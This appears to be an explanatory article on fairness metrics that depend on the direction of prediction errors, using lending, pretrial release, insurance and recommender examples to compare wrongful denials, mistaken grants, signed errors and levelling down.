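# Fairness metrics that depend on the direction of prediction errors

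## Predictions, outcomes and the direction of an error

A fairness metric is a statistic for checking whether a predictive model works as well for one group of people as for another, such as women and men, or Black and white defendants. Many fairness metrics measure only how often a model is wrong, or by how much. Others depend on the direction of the error, because overly pessimistic predictions tend to hurt different people than overly optimistic ones. The standard examples come from pretrial release and lending, the two settings that *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses throughout its catalogue of fairness definitions.

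Suppose a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial after a risk-assessment tool predicts a missed court appearance, when the defendant would have come back for every court date. Suppose also that a bank refuses a loan after its model predicts a default, when the applicant would have repaid in full. Both predictions are wrong in the same way, because each is worse than what the person would have done. But the defendant is usually called a "false positive" and the applicant a "false negative", so matching errors across the two fields by name alone pairs the wrong ones.

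### Outcome, prediction, decision and code

Part of the trouble is that four different things sit behind each of these cases, and the literature often runs them together.

The actual outcome is what a person does, or would do given the chance, such as returning to court or repaying a loan. In practice the data contain only a stand-in for it. Pretrial tools usually measure crime by re-arrest, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that a group whom police arrest more readily will then look more criminal in the data. Outcomes are also recorded only for people who got the decision they wanted, because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to skip court and an applicant without a loan has nothing to repay. Researchers call this problem selective labels. It also affects official statistics. PSA's *Key Data and Operational Information* (2026), a page of figures from Washington, DC's pretrial services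 agency, reports that 88% of defendants stayed free of new arrests in fiscal year 2025, when 19,007 defendants were awaiting trial in the community. That figure doesn't measure how the people in jail would have behaved if released.

The prediction is the model's output. It often starts as a score, such as a 0.7 probability of repaying. To turn scores into yes-or-no predictions, someone picks a threshold. A score at or above the threshold counts as "will repay", and a lower score counts as "will default".

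The decision is what the judge or the loan officer then does. Judges can release a person outright, set bail or require supervision, and banks can vary the terms of a loan. Most of the research reduces these options to releasing or detaining the person, or granting or denying the loan.

A decision doesn't follow from a prediction alone, as Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, show for a bank that wants to maximise its profit. Let p be the applicant's probability of repaying, α the bank's profit if the applicant repays, β its loss if the applicant defaults, and γ what the bank would earn by putting the money somewhere else. The expected value of lending is pα − (1 − p)β. The bank should lend when this is greater than γ, which rearranges to:

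p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

Suppose a loan earns the bank 100 on repayment and costs it 400 on default. If the money has no other use, the threshold for lending is a repayment probability of 400/500, or 0.80. If another investment would bring in 20, the threshold rises to 420/500, or 0.84. Suppose also that the model scores an applicant at 0.82 when their true chance of repaying is 0.90, so the score is 0.08 too low. With the same model and score, the applicant gets the loan under the first threshold but not under the second.

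For this reason, Scantamburlo and colleagues treat fairness as a property of the model and decision rule together, and think it misleading to call a prediction fair without stating how it becomes a decision. However, according to *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), most work on fair machine learning does not distinguish decisions from predicted labels. Treating them as the same assumes that everyone with a favorable prediction gets the favorable decision. This assumption is harmless in a worked example but much less so in a courtroom, where the judge can overrule the tool.

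Finally, someone has to code one outcome as 1 and the other as 0. The outcome coded as 1 is the positive class. Mitchell and colleagues use 1 for re-arrest in the bail case and 1 for repayment in the lending case. They code the decisions to match, with 1 for "detain" and 1 for "grant", so that a decision is correct whenever the two numbers agree. Under this coding, 1 is unfavorable for the defendant but favorable for the borrower.

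### Better and worse outcomes

Prediction errors raise a question of fairness only if the people concerned have reason to prefer one result to another. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, states that discrimination can occur only when the target, the variable that the model predicts, is "polar", meaning that some of its values are better than others. For example, getting a loan is better than not getting one, a "golden client" package is better than a silver one, which is better than a bronze one, and an interest rate of 3% is better than 5%. If a model sorted customers between two equally good packages, it might make more mistakes for some groups than for others, but no mistake would give a customer a better or worse result.

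All of Žliobaitė's examples are treatments, things that an institution does to or for a person. A model for lending or bail usually predicts the person's own behaviour instead, and which behaviour counts as favourable depends on the decision it supports. Repayment is a favourable outcome because it supports approving the loan, and the loan is the favourable decision because the applicant wants it. Returning to court without a new arrest is likewise a favourable outcome, and release is the favourable decision that tends to go with it. Software researchers classify outcomes in the same way. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) lists "good credit", "high income" and "no recidivism" as favourable labels.

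A prediction of a favourable outcome usually leads to a favourable decision, but not always. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to study the kind of model that colleges use to identify students at risk of not finishing their programmes. Finishing is the favourable outcome, but a student who is predicted to finish gets no call from an adviser, so one who is quietly struggling gets no help. A student who is doing fine, on the other hand, may take being flagged as at risk as a judgement that they don't belong. Whether being flagged is favourable therefore depends on whether the student needs help, and a team has to settle this before it can say which errors are harmful.

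Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that neither the European Union's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. The choice of metric depends on the companies that provide the systems, standards bodies and, in the end, how non-discrimination law is interpreted. They also note that many decisions with legal weight use more than two grades, such as credit tiers or hospital triage levels. The direction of an error is still meaningful in these cases if the grades are ordered from worse to better.

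### Why "positive" does not mean good

In statistics, a positive result is whichever outcome the analyst coded as 1, which may not be "positive" in the everyday sense of welcome. A positive medical test, for example, can mean a tumour. In risk assessment, the positive is normally the outcome people fear. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call a failure, such as an arrest for a violent crime, a "positive" because it motivates the assessment, though they add that the designations are arbitrary.

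Other authors use the opposite convention. In their college study, McConvey and colleagues define the positive class as "predicted successful" and tell readers who are used to "positive" meaning "flagged" to swap the terms. But one of their accuracy measures uses inverted scores, with the at-risk students as the positives, so the study uses both conventions.

The clash matters most for the phrase "false positive". *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cautions that a high false positive rate does not mean that a group is being harmed, because the positive label in its experiments is the favourable one, and a false positive is someone who receives it without qualifying. Berk and colleagues use the phrase for a person who would have succeeded on parole but whom the algorithm predicted would fail. Both usages are correct in their own settings, but a reader who applies one in the other's setting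 will confuse a group that the errors favour with one that they harm.

It is safer to name errors by what happens to the person. A wrongful denial is a person who would have had the favourable outcome but whom the model predicts not to. A mistaken grant is a person who would not have had it but whom the model predicts to have it. Both names assume that the decision follows the prediction. With the two kinds of correct prediction, they fill the four cells of the confusion table, the standard cross-tabulation of what a model predicted against what happened:

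| Actual outcome | Predicted outcome | Label-neutral name | Usual name if repaying is 1 | Usual name if re-arrest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | Correct favourable prediction | True positive | True negative |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | Wrongful denial | False negative | False positive |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | Mistaken grant | False positive | False negative |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Correct unfavourable prediction | True negative | True positive |

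The base rate also needs a consistent definition, because Berk and colleagues allow it to be either the proportion of failures or the proportion of successes. If it always means the share of a group with the favourable outcome, the Washington figure gives a base rate of 88%, the share of defendants who stayed free of arrest. An analyst who counted re-arrests would report 12% for the same defendants.

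### The sign of an error

The signed error is the prediction minus the actual outcome. With repaying coded as 1 and defaulting as 0, an applicant with a score of 0.7 has a signed error of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 if they repay and 0.7 − 0 = +0.7 if they default.

Neither number shows that the model is biased. People either repay or they don't, so any score strictly between 0 and 1 will be too high or too low for each person. The average error over a group is what matters. If ten people have a score of 0.7 and seven of them repay, the errors add up to 7 × (−0.3) + 3 × 0.7 = 0, and the scores were right on average. If nine repay, the sum is 9 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.7 = −2, an average of −0.2 per person. This is underprediction, which means that the model predicts less of the favourable outcome than occurs, on average over a group. Overprediction is the reverse. Coding default as 1 would flip the signs, but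 this would still be underprediction, because the term refers to the favourable outcome however it is coded.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the idea of defining bias by the direction of prediction errors to T. Anne Cleary, who studied college admissions tests in the 1960s. She called a test biased against or towards a subgroup when the grades it predicted for them were "consistently too high or too low". Žliobaitė subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome, so underprediction is positive. Other papers subtract in the opposite order, so the meaning of a minus sign depends on the paper's convention.

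The same scheme works for yes-or-no predictions. With the favourable outcome as 1, each wrongful denial has a signed error of −1, each mistaken grant has +1, and each correct prediction has 0. The average for a group is therefore the number of mistaken grants minus the number of wrongful denials, divided by the size of the group. The two kinds of error can cancel out, as they do for the women in a made-up parole example from Berk and colleagues. Of 1,000 women, 500 succeed on parole and the algorithm predicts 500 successes, so the average signed error is zero. Yet the algorithm is wrong about 400 of the women, predicting failure for 200 who succeed and success for 200 who fail. Among 1,500 men, there are 200 wrongful denials and 400 mistaken grants. The algorithm predicts 700 successes but only 500 occur, so the average signed error is about +0.13.

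### A loan example with two groups

*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) uses an example of 100 loan applicants, 60 in an "orange" group and 40 in a "blue" group. If the bank lent to everyone, 40 orange applicants would repay and 20 would default, while 20 blue applicants would repay and 20 would default. Repaying is the favourable outcome, so the base rate is two thirds for the orange group and one half for the blue group.

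The model finds some of the good borrowers and misses others. It predicts repayment for 28 of the 40 orange applicants who would repay, and for 8 of the 20 blue ones. It correctly predicts default for 12 of the 20 orange defaulters and 16 of the 20 blue defaulters. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Orange group | Blue group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, predicted to repay | 28 | 8 | 36 |
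| Would repay, predicted to default (wrongful denials) | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Would default, predicted to repay (mistaken grants) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Would default, predicted to default | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Garg and colleagues keep the groups small to simplify the arithmetic and note that a real assessment would need far more people. Their example also gives the outcome for all 100 applicants, including the 52 who the model predicts will default. A real bank that followed the model would reject those 52 and never learn that 24 of them would have repaid their loans.

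Each group has 12 of those 24 wrongful denials. But 40 people in the orange group would repay and only 20 in the blue group would, so the wrongful denials affect 60% of the blue applicants who would repay, compared with 30% of the orange ones.

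## Why errors in one direction may count for more

The loan model's wrongful denials fall hardest on the blue group, but its mistaken grants go mostly to the orange group. It predicts repayment for 8 of the 20 orange applicants who would default, and for only 4 of the 20 blue ones. A team that looks only at wrongful denials needs a reason for leaving these other errors out. The case for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

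1. One result is better for the person than the other, so an error can leave them worse off.
2. Wrongful denials and mistaken grants happen to different people.
3. A wrongful denial costs its victim more than a mistaken grant costs anyone.
4. So if a model makes wrongful denials more often in one group than in another, that gap is the one to measure.

The first premise, that one result is better for the person, plainly holds for loans and pretrial release. It fails for a choice such as left-handed or right-handed scissors, an example from *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023).

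The harmful direction of error can also change when the same technology is put to a new use. If police use facial recognition to look for people with outstanding warrants, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that when a government uses it to check visa compliance, the harmful error is a missed match, which could end in deportation.

The two errors happen to different people by definition, because an applicant either would repay a given loan or wouldn't, so nobody can experience both errors over the same loan. A group's helpful errors therefore don't make up for its harmful ones. A blue applicant who would have repaid but is refused gains nothing when the bank lends to a different blue applicant who can't repay. This also means that two groups can have similar overall error rates while one gets most of the helpful errors and the other most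 of the harmful ones. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call this "disparate asymmetry" in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. Their example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, whose errors more often penalised Black defendants and more often benefited white ones.

### Which error costs more?

Most of the disagreement is about which of the two errors is worse, and by how much. Criminal law traditionally holds that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. Cofone and Strandburg apply similar reasoning to food stamps, where turning away a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than helping a family that doesn't. Neither example establishes which error is worse in decisions about loans or bail. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) argues that no calculation can settle how much weight to give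 each error, and that the weights have to come from values and mission. Yet a decision-maker can't avoid choosing them, because any decision threshold reflects a view of how bad each error is, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes.

One objection is that a loan the borrower can't repay is no favour. Cofone and Strandburg describe how people who receive credit unwisely are likely to fail in the long run and end up in a worse financial position. The damage can spread to others in their group, because defaults reinforce stereotypes of unreliability, feed back into the data behind credit scores and strain the finances of people close to the borrower. (Researchers have also modelled how loans raise or lower borrowers' scores over time.)

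Mistaken grants can do real harm without changing which group the errors hurt more. Suppose a wrongful denial does harm w to an applicant and a mistaken grant does harm m to the borrower, with the same values in both groups. The average harm per applicant is then (12w + 8m)/60 in the orange group and (12w + 4m)/40 in the blue group. The blue group is worse off whenever w is more than a third of m, so it is worse off even if a mistaken grant does twice as much harm as a wrongful denial.

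But if the loan does four times as much harm, the orange group is worse off, and a team that counted only wrongful denials would pick the wrong group. The harm could be that large if borrowers who default lose their homes while refused applicants can try another bank. The reply is also weak when lenders profit from risky loans, as Cofone and Strandburg say they did before the subprime mortgage crisis.

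A default doesn't always weaken a borrower's case for credit, though. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) point out in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that an unfair model may lead to a very high interest rate instead of a refusal, and that the high rate makes default more likely. The pessimistic prediction then helps cause the default that seems to confirm it.

One objection in the bail setting is that a mistaken release can lead to a crime that harms someone else. The victim may live in the defendant's neighbourhood, so a group that gains from more releases could also lose from more crime.

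Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, compared the harms of detention and crime directly by asking people to imagine being a detainee and being a crime victim, and to say how much time in jail would be as bad as each crime. The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. Answers were very consistent across race, gender and class, and were similar among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

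These answers imply a very high bar for detention. Let D be the harm of a period in jail, V the harm of the crime, and p the probability that the person would commit it if released. Detention averts an expected harm of pV and inflicts D, so it does more good than harm only if:

p > D / V

A month in jail and an aggravated assault count as equally harmful, so jailing someone who was certain to commit an assault that month would prevent only as much harm as it caused. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of one widely used risk tool in which the highest-risk defendants had a 2.5% chance of re-arrest for a violent offence within a month. At that rate, a court would have to jail forty people for a month each to prevent one such offence. Re-arrest rates miss crimes that never lead to an arrest, but even if the true risk were four times as high, the court would still have to jail ten people to prevent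 one offence.

The calculation counts D in full for everyone detained, including those who would have offended. Stevenson and Mayson defend this by arguing that American law forbids punishment before trial, so a court can't give a defendant's welfare less weight because the defendant is probably guilty. They also leave out wider effects, such as public fear and the cost of running jails, and expect some of these to favor detention and others release.

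Detention may not reduce crime over a longer period. *Research roundup*, from the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, cites a study of defendants who were jailed and then released before trial. Their risk of re-arrest was 24% if they were held for one day and 45% if they were held for three. Courts may hold riskier people for longer, so these figures don't show that jail caused the difference. The roundup also cites research from Harris County, Texas, where misdemeanour defendants jailed for at least a week faced 11% more new misdemeanour charges within a month of their bail hearings than those who were released.

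The case for treating wrongful detention as the worse error is weakest when a specific person is in danger. Stevenson and Mayson concede that it can seem unjust to give a defendant's welfare the same weight as that of someone the defendant has credibly threatened. Child protection is an even harder case, because the child suffers if an agency wrongly clears a violent parent. Cofone and Strandburg accept that an agency should probably lean towards false alarms there, though these can also severely harm families.

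Lenders have a financial reason to give more weight to wrongful approvals. The bank described earlier loses 400 on a default but gives up only 100 when it turns away a good borrower. Read literally, "anyone" in the third premise includes the bank, so the premise is false in this case unless a wrongful refusal costs the applicant more than 400.

But the bank's losses don't fall on the orange or the blue group, so they matter for deciding how much the bank should lend, and much less for judging which group its errors harm. Cofone and Strandburg add that institutions often choose errors that harm other people. An employer with plenty of qualified applicants loses little by rejecting good ones. Police departments that bought PredPol, a system for predicting where crimes will happen, had reason to complain about missed crimes but not about false alarms, which made up at least 99.4% of the system's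 predictions in one investigation. Cofone and Strandburg would require decision-makers to justify a lopsided pattern of errors and disclose enough about the system for others to check the justification.

This reply has limits too, because a bank that loses money on bad loans may charge everyone more or stop lending to the people who most need credit. Cofone and Strandburg themselves think a lender's caution may be right for some kinds of credit and wrong for others, such as student loans, because society shares in the benefits of education.

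The third premise is therefore often plausible for bail, but in lending it depends on the terms of the loan. Even where it holds, the conclusion is too strong. If wrongful denials do more harm, they should get more weight, but mistaken grants should still get some. A wrongful denial may also do more harm in one group than in the other, for example if one has fewer alternative lenders. The groups would then be harmed unequally even if their rates of wrongful denial were equal.

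### An equal chance of error for everyone

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, argue that everyone should have the same probability of an error, whatever their true outcome. They separate who should get a scarce good from how reliably an institution identifies those people. Some people may deserve or need more of the good, but the paper gives "no obvious reason" why anyone should deserve or need a higher probability of error.

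Equal wrongful denial rates don't meet this standard. Suppose the bank cut the blue group's wrongful denials from 12 to 6, so that both groups had a rate of 30%, and mistakenly granted loans to 40% of the defaulters in each group. Orange and blue applicants would then face the same risks, but people who would default would still be more likely to get a wrong prediction than people who would repay. Kuppler and colleagues see no justification for that difference, because a person's true outcome may entitle them to a loan but not to a more accurate prediction.

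They think equal accuracy, meaning the same share of correct predictions in each group, comes closer to what they want, but it still isn't very close because accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of the errors. The loan model makes 20 errors among the 60 orange applicants, and its accuracy for that group would be two thirds whether the 20 people it misjudged would all repay or all default.

The equal-chance view is attractive because it does not require anyone to assign a value to a day in jail, but it treats all errors as equally serious. A criminal court that convicted 1% of innocent defendants and acquitted 10% of guilty ones would fail its test, while a court that got 5% of each group wrong would pass. The first court is preferable under the traditional principle that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

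Scantamburlo and colleagues judge fairness by how decisions affect people's lives, which is a reason to side with tradition here. Mittelstadt and colleagues object more directly to the equal-chance view. They argue that it leaves out the harm of making predictions worse for one group in order to match another, such as the extra cancers that doctors would miss.

A later version of the view, in *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), leaves more room for the direction of errors. It requires "error fairness", meaning that prediction errors shouldn't depend systematically on any feature of the person, and treats the justice of the decision rule as a separate matter. For example, a bank's rule of lending to the applicants most likely to repay might be just, even if its algorithm unfairly underpredicts repayment for women. On this account, underprediction for one group is always a fault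 in the prediction, and arguments about who deserves or needs the loan concern the decision rule.

### Closing a gap by making people worse off

Whether a team compares wrongful denials or all errors, it can reach equality in a way that helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Kuppler and colleagues illustrate it with two people who could receive either 1 and 10 units of some good, or 1 unit each. Someone who cares only about equality has to choose 1 unit each, although this makes one person worse off and the other no better off. Kuppler and colleagues list this among the reasons to reject strict equality in the distribution of goods, but they still ask for strict equality in the distribution of errors, where the same problem arises. Giving priority to the person with least would avoid the problem, because that person gains nothing when the other loses 9 units.

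Mittelstadt and colleagues show how this could happen in medicine with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers begin by moving borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". This finds more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans, which is a reasonable trade-off. Eventually, further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. The developers can still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The rates of missed cases then match, but the system misses more cancers among white patients and finds no more among Black patients.

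The loan example shows why the size of the gap can't reveal which of these things happened. Here are three invented ways of making the bank's two wrongful denial rates equal:

| Change | Orange wrongful denials | Blue wrongful denials | Gap | Total wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 points | 24 |
| Approve more good blue applicants | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 | 18 |
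| Move both groups to the middle | 18 of 40 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0 | 27 |
| Reject more good orange applicants | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 | 36 |

All three changes reduce the gap to zero, but the last leaves twice as many good borrowers without loans as the first. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates, so it is zero whether both rates are 30% or both are 60%. It can even shrink while both groups become worse off. If the rates rose to 70% and 80%, the gap would fall from 30 points to 10. To tell improvement from levelling down, a team needs at least each group's rate before and after the change.

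Standard software tends to produce something like the middle option. Developers usually ask for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness metric, and changing borderline predictions reduces accuracy the least. Moving borderline people up in one group and down in the other therefore closes a gap with the smallest loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with three metrics. Each time, the worse-performing group's rate rose and the better-performing group's rate fell.

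Mittelstadt and colleagues needed a further test to show that the men's losses were avoidable. They raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to match the rate for men, which they left unchanged. This made the rates equal without the men's losses, but it reduced overall accuracy somewhat.

In 2022 Meta settled a US government case about discrimination in how it delivers housing adverts. The settlement requires Meta to limit a measure called variance, the difference between each group's share of an advert's views and its share of the eligible audience's views of all adverts. If men account for 50% of the eligible audience's views of all adverts but only 40% of the views of a housing advert, the variance is 0.1.

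Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical adverts with and without Meta's corrective system. The legal measure, variance by race, was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs that measured it. But the adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average with the system. In four of six tests of a hair-product advert, which the unmodified system showed mostly to Black users and women, both of the groups compared lost exposure. Competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference, because the adverts in each pair went to separate audiences. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertising budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

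Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest treating the choice of a metric as a choice about which harm to reduce. They list the harms and remedies for the common metrics, most of which are simplified here:

| Metric | What it equalises between groups | Direct harm | Example | Direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people selected | Not being selected | Hiring, loans, education | Change the selection rate |
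| Equal opportunity | Share of actual positives that the model finds | Missed positives | Cancer screening | Find more of the positives |
| False positive rate balance | Share of actual negatives wrongly flagged | Negatives flagged as positive | Police mistaking someone for a person of interest | Flag fewer of the negatives |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people who are actual positives | Negatives flagged as positive | The same police example | Make flags more reliable |
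| Equalised odds | Both error rates | Both errors, with harms that can't be directly compared | Treating illness with risky surgery | Reduce both errors, if possible |
| Overall accuracy equality | Share of correct predictions | Both errors, equally harmful | Left- or right-handed scissors | Raise accuracy |

The remedy for missed cancers is to find more cancers, which a gap statistic doesn't require. The table also puts loans under demographic parity, which Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend when past data may be prejudiced and nobody agrees on the true outcomes. This raises a problem for the argument about wrongful denials, because a team can't reliably count them if the records can't show who would have repaid.

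They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. The bank might cap each group's wrongful denial rate at 30%. It would then have to approve more good blue applicants, and would gain nothing by rejecting good orange ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a baseline for each group, based on how that group would fare without any fairness rule, to prevent levelling down. Under either approach, a bank that lowers its threshold to approve more good blue applicants will usually also approve some who default, so it still has to decide how bad a mistaken grant is.

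Sometimes one group has to lose for another to gain. If a bank can make only 48 loans, each extra loan to a blue applicant means one fewer for an orange applicant. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't count this as levelling down, because the loss makes someone else's gain possible. Cancer prediction is different, since finding a tumour in one patient doesn't prevent finding one in another.

They also accept that real levelling down can be a useful tactic. When campaigners challenged Oregon's ban on same-sex marriage, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had ruled. The measure was temporary and was meant to speed up the extension of marriage to same-sex couples. A developer could likewise make a model worse for the better-served group to stop a company from using it before it works for everyone. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate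 its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, leaving Black and white residents equally without access.

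## Measuring over- and underprediction in scores and ratings

Many models predict a number, such as a probability of repaying, a medical bill or a star rating, so their errors vary in size as well as direction. Fairness measures for these models usually start from each group's average signed error, which is the average of the prediction minus the actual outcome. For the yes-or-no predictions in the loan example, this equals mistaken grants minus wrongful denials, divided by the size of the group. The result is (8 − 12)/60, or about −0.07, for the orange group and (4 − 12)/40, or −0.20, for the blue group. The model underpredicts repayment for both groups, but by three times as much for the blue group.

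### Three senses of "directional"

A fairness measure can depend on direction in three ways. If the blue group is the disadvantaged one, they give these results for the loans:

| Sense | What counts | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Every error, with its plus or minus sign | −0.20 for blue and −0.07 for orange, a difference of −0.13 |
| One-sided error | Only errors in one direction, here underpredictions | 12/40 = 0.30 for blue and 12/60 = 0.20 for orange, a difference of 0.10 |
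| One-sided gap | A gap between groups, but only if it leaves the disadvantaged group worse off | 0.13, which would be 0 if the groups' errors were swapped |

Two papers from November 2026 use "directional" for a one-sided gap, although neither of them measures prediction errors. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, studied the smallest changes that would turn a refused credit application into a successful one. They define the burden on the unprivileged group as:

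B = max(0, average effort in the unprivileged group − average effort in the privileged group)

The burden is 1 if refused women would have to change three things about their applications and refused men two, but 0 if those numbers are reversed.

The same paper uses a two-sided rule for the models' predictions, accepting any ratio between the groups from 0.80 to 1.25. In one dataset, a model approved creditworthy applicants from the unprivileged group at 1.33 times the privileged group's rate, which counted as unfair. The burden formula would have counted a gap in the unprivileged group's favour as zero. Reweighting the training data brought the ratio to 1.00, but across all five datasets it raised the average burden, measured as the distance between the refused application and the successful one, from 0.0076 to 0.0121.

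Small samples can inflate a one-sided gap. The smallest of the five datasets had only 14 refused applicants from the unprivileged group to test. With so few people, the difference between groups will often be above or below zero by chance. The formula changes negative differences to 0 but keeps positive ones, so two groups with identical burdens would seem to have a gap when the results are averaged over many tests.

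*B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by comparing its result with what chance would produce. The abstract mentions reoffending data, but the paper analyses car insurance premiums in Chicago. For each pair of areas, it multiplies three quantities: how similar their insurance risks are, how much they differ in their likelihood of having a minority population, and how much their premiums differ beyond a set tolerance. The symmetric version of the measure adds up these products for all pairs, while the directional version includes only pairs in which the area more likely to have a minority population pays more.

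Some pairs will go that way even if premiums are unrelated to race, so the directional total is usually above zero. Jafta and colleagues shuffled the data and found that chance would rarely produce a total above 0.00372. Their first estimate was 0.0037, just below that threshold. When they allowed for uncertainty about the areas' demographics, the estimate rose to 0.0040, with a 95% interval from 0.0039 to 0.0041. They estimated the corresponding difference in premiums at about $59, or 11–12% of the median.

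A one-sided gap suits an audit that checks only whether a particular group is worse off. It can't show that a correction has gone too far, because it is 0 both when the groups are equal and when the correction has left the other group much worse off.

### Comparing average errors

The simplest signed measure is the mean residual difference, where "residual" is a statistician's word for the error left over after a prediction:

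mean residual difference = average of (predicted − actual) in the group − average of (predicted − actual) among everyone else

For the blue group this is −0.20 − (−0.07), or about −0.13. Calders and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the two averages should be equal, though not necessarily zero, a condition known as balanced residuals. The bank's model would meet this condition if it underpredicted repayment by 0.20 on average in both groups.

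Žliobaitė suggests using the difference in average error between groups as a measure of discrimination, but warns that it can mislead when the records are discriminatory. Suppose a company has paid men $30 an hour and women $25 for the same work. A model that predicts exactly these wages has no errors, so the measure is zero, but using the model to set pay would continue the discrimination. A model that predicts $30 for everyone treats men and women identically, but its average error is zero for men and $5 for women, so the measure shows a $5 gap.

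In this second result, the model predicts higher wages for women than the company paid them, so a signed measure shows a gap in the women's favour. Žliobaitė takes the result as a false alarm about discrimination against the protected group, but only someone who ignored the sign would read it as a harm to women. The measure does still give the better score to the model that reproduces the unfair wages, because every error is relative to the recorded wages.

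### Underpredicted patients and underpaid insurers

US health insurance has its own signed measure of prediction error. Regulators use a formula that predicts each person's medical spending to adjust payments to insurers, so that plans with sicker members get more money. A high prediction is favourable here. If the formula predicts too little spending for people with a particular condition, insurers lose money on them. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, cite evidence that insurers respond by changing which drugs, services and doctors they cover, to make their plans less attractive to those people.

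Health economists call the average error for one group its net compensation:

net compensation = average of (predicted − actual) in the group

If people with a mental health or substance use disorder cost $10,000 on average and the formula predicts $8,000, their net compensation is −$2,000. Unlike the mean residual difference, net compensation uses only the group's own data. An insurer that loses an average of $2,000 on these members has a reason to avoid them even if it loses the same amount on everyone else. The predictive ratio expresses the shortfall in relative terms by dividing predicted spending by actual spending, which gives 0.80 here.

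Zink and Rose tested ways of fixing the shortfall on a random sample of 100,000 privately insured people. They used age, sex and diagnoses from 2015 to predict spending in 2016. About 14% of the sample had a mental health or substance use disorder. R² is the share of the variation in spending that a formula explains:

| Method | R² | Net compensation, people with a disorder | Net compensation, everyone else | Mean residual difference |
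|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | −$1,872 | $293 | −$2,165 |
| Penalty on the mean residual difference | 12.8% | −$1,208 | $188 | −$1,396 |
| Penalty on net compensation | 12.5% | −$232 | $34 | −$266 |
| Predicted average must equal actual average | 12.4% | −$46 | $4 | −$50 |

The ordinary regression's errors average almost zero over the whole sample because small overpayments for the healthy majority offset large underpayments for the minority. The strictest method removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² by half a percentage point. Zink and Rose's new method, which limits the covariance between group membership and the error, achieved the same results. They limited the covariance in only one direction because they were mainly concerned with underpayment.

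The penalty on net compensation is one-sided, so it can lead the regression to overpredict. It adds the group's average underprediction, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the quantity that the regression minimises. Once the group's average prediction exceeds its average spending, this term becomes negative, and raising predictions further still reduces the total until the loss of accuracy outweighs the reduction. The method worked well with a weight of 10,000, but with a weight of 30,000 it heavily overpaid for people with a disorder, and R² fell to 9%. The penalty on the mean residual difference, by contrast, is squared, so it grows as the difference moves away from zero in either direction.

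No method was best in every case. In simulations where the regression left out relevant variables or had the wrong form, the strictest methods often lost much more accuracy, while the penalty on net compensation lost less. Zink and Rose acknowledge that all these measures depend on recorded spending being unbiased.

### Four measures for ratings

Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, adapted signed errors to recommender systems, which predict how much each user would like each item. Their running example is a system that recommends university courses. If few women have rated computer science courses, the system may underestimate how much women would enjoy them, and might never recommend one to a student who would excel in it.

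For each item j, let wⱼ be the average prediction for women minus the women's average rating, and let mⱼ be the same for men. With n items, the four measures are:

- Value unfairness = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ − mⱼ|
- Absolute unfairness = (1/n) Σ | |wⱼ| − |mⱼ| |
- Underestimation unfairness = (1/n) Σ |max(0, −wⱼ) − max(0, −mⱼ)|
- Overestimation unfairness = (1/n) Σ |max(0, wⱼ) − max(0, mⱼ)|

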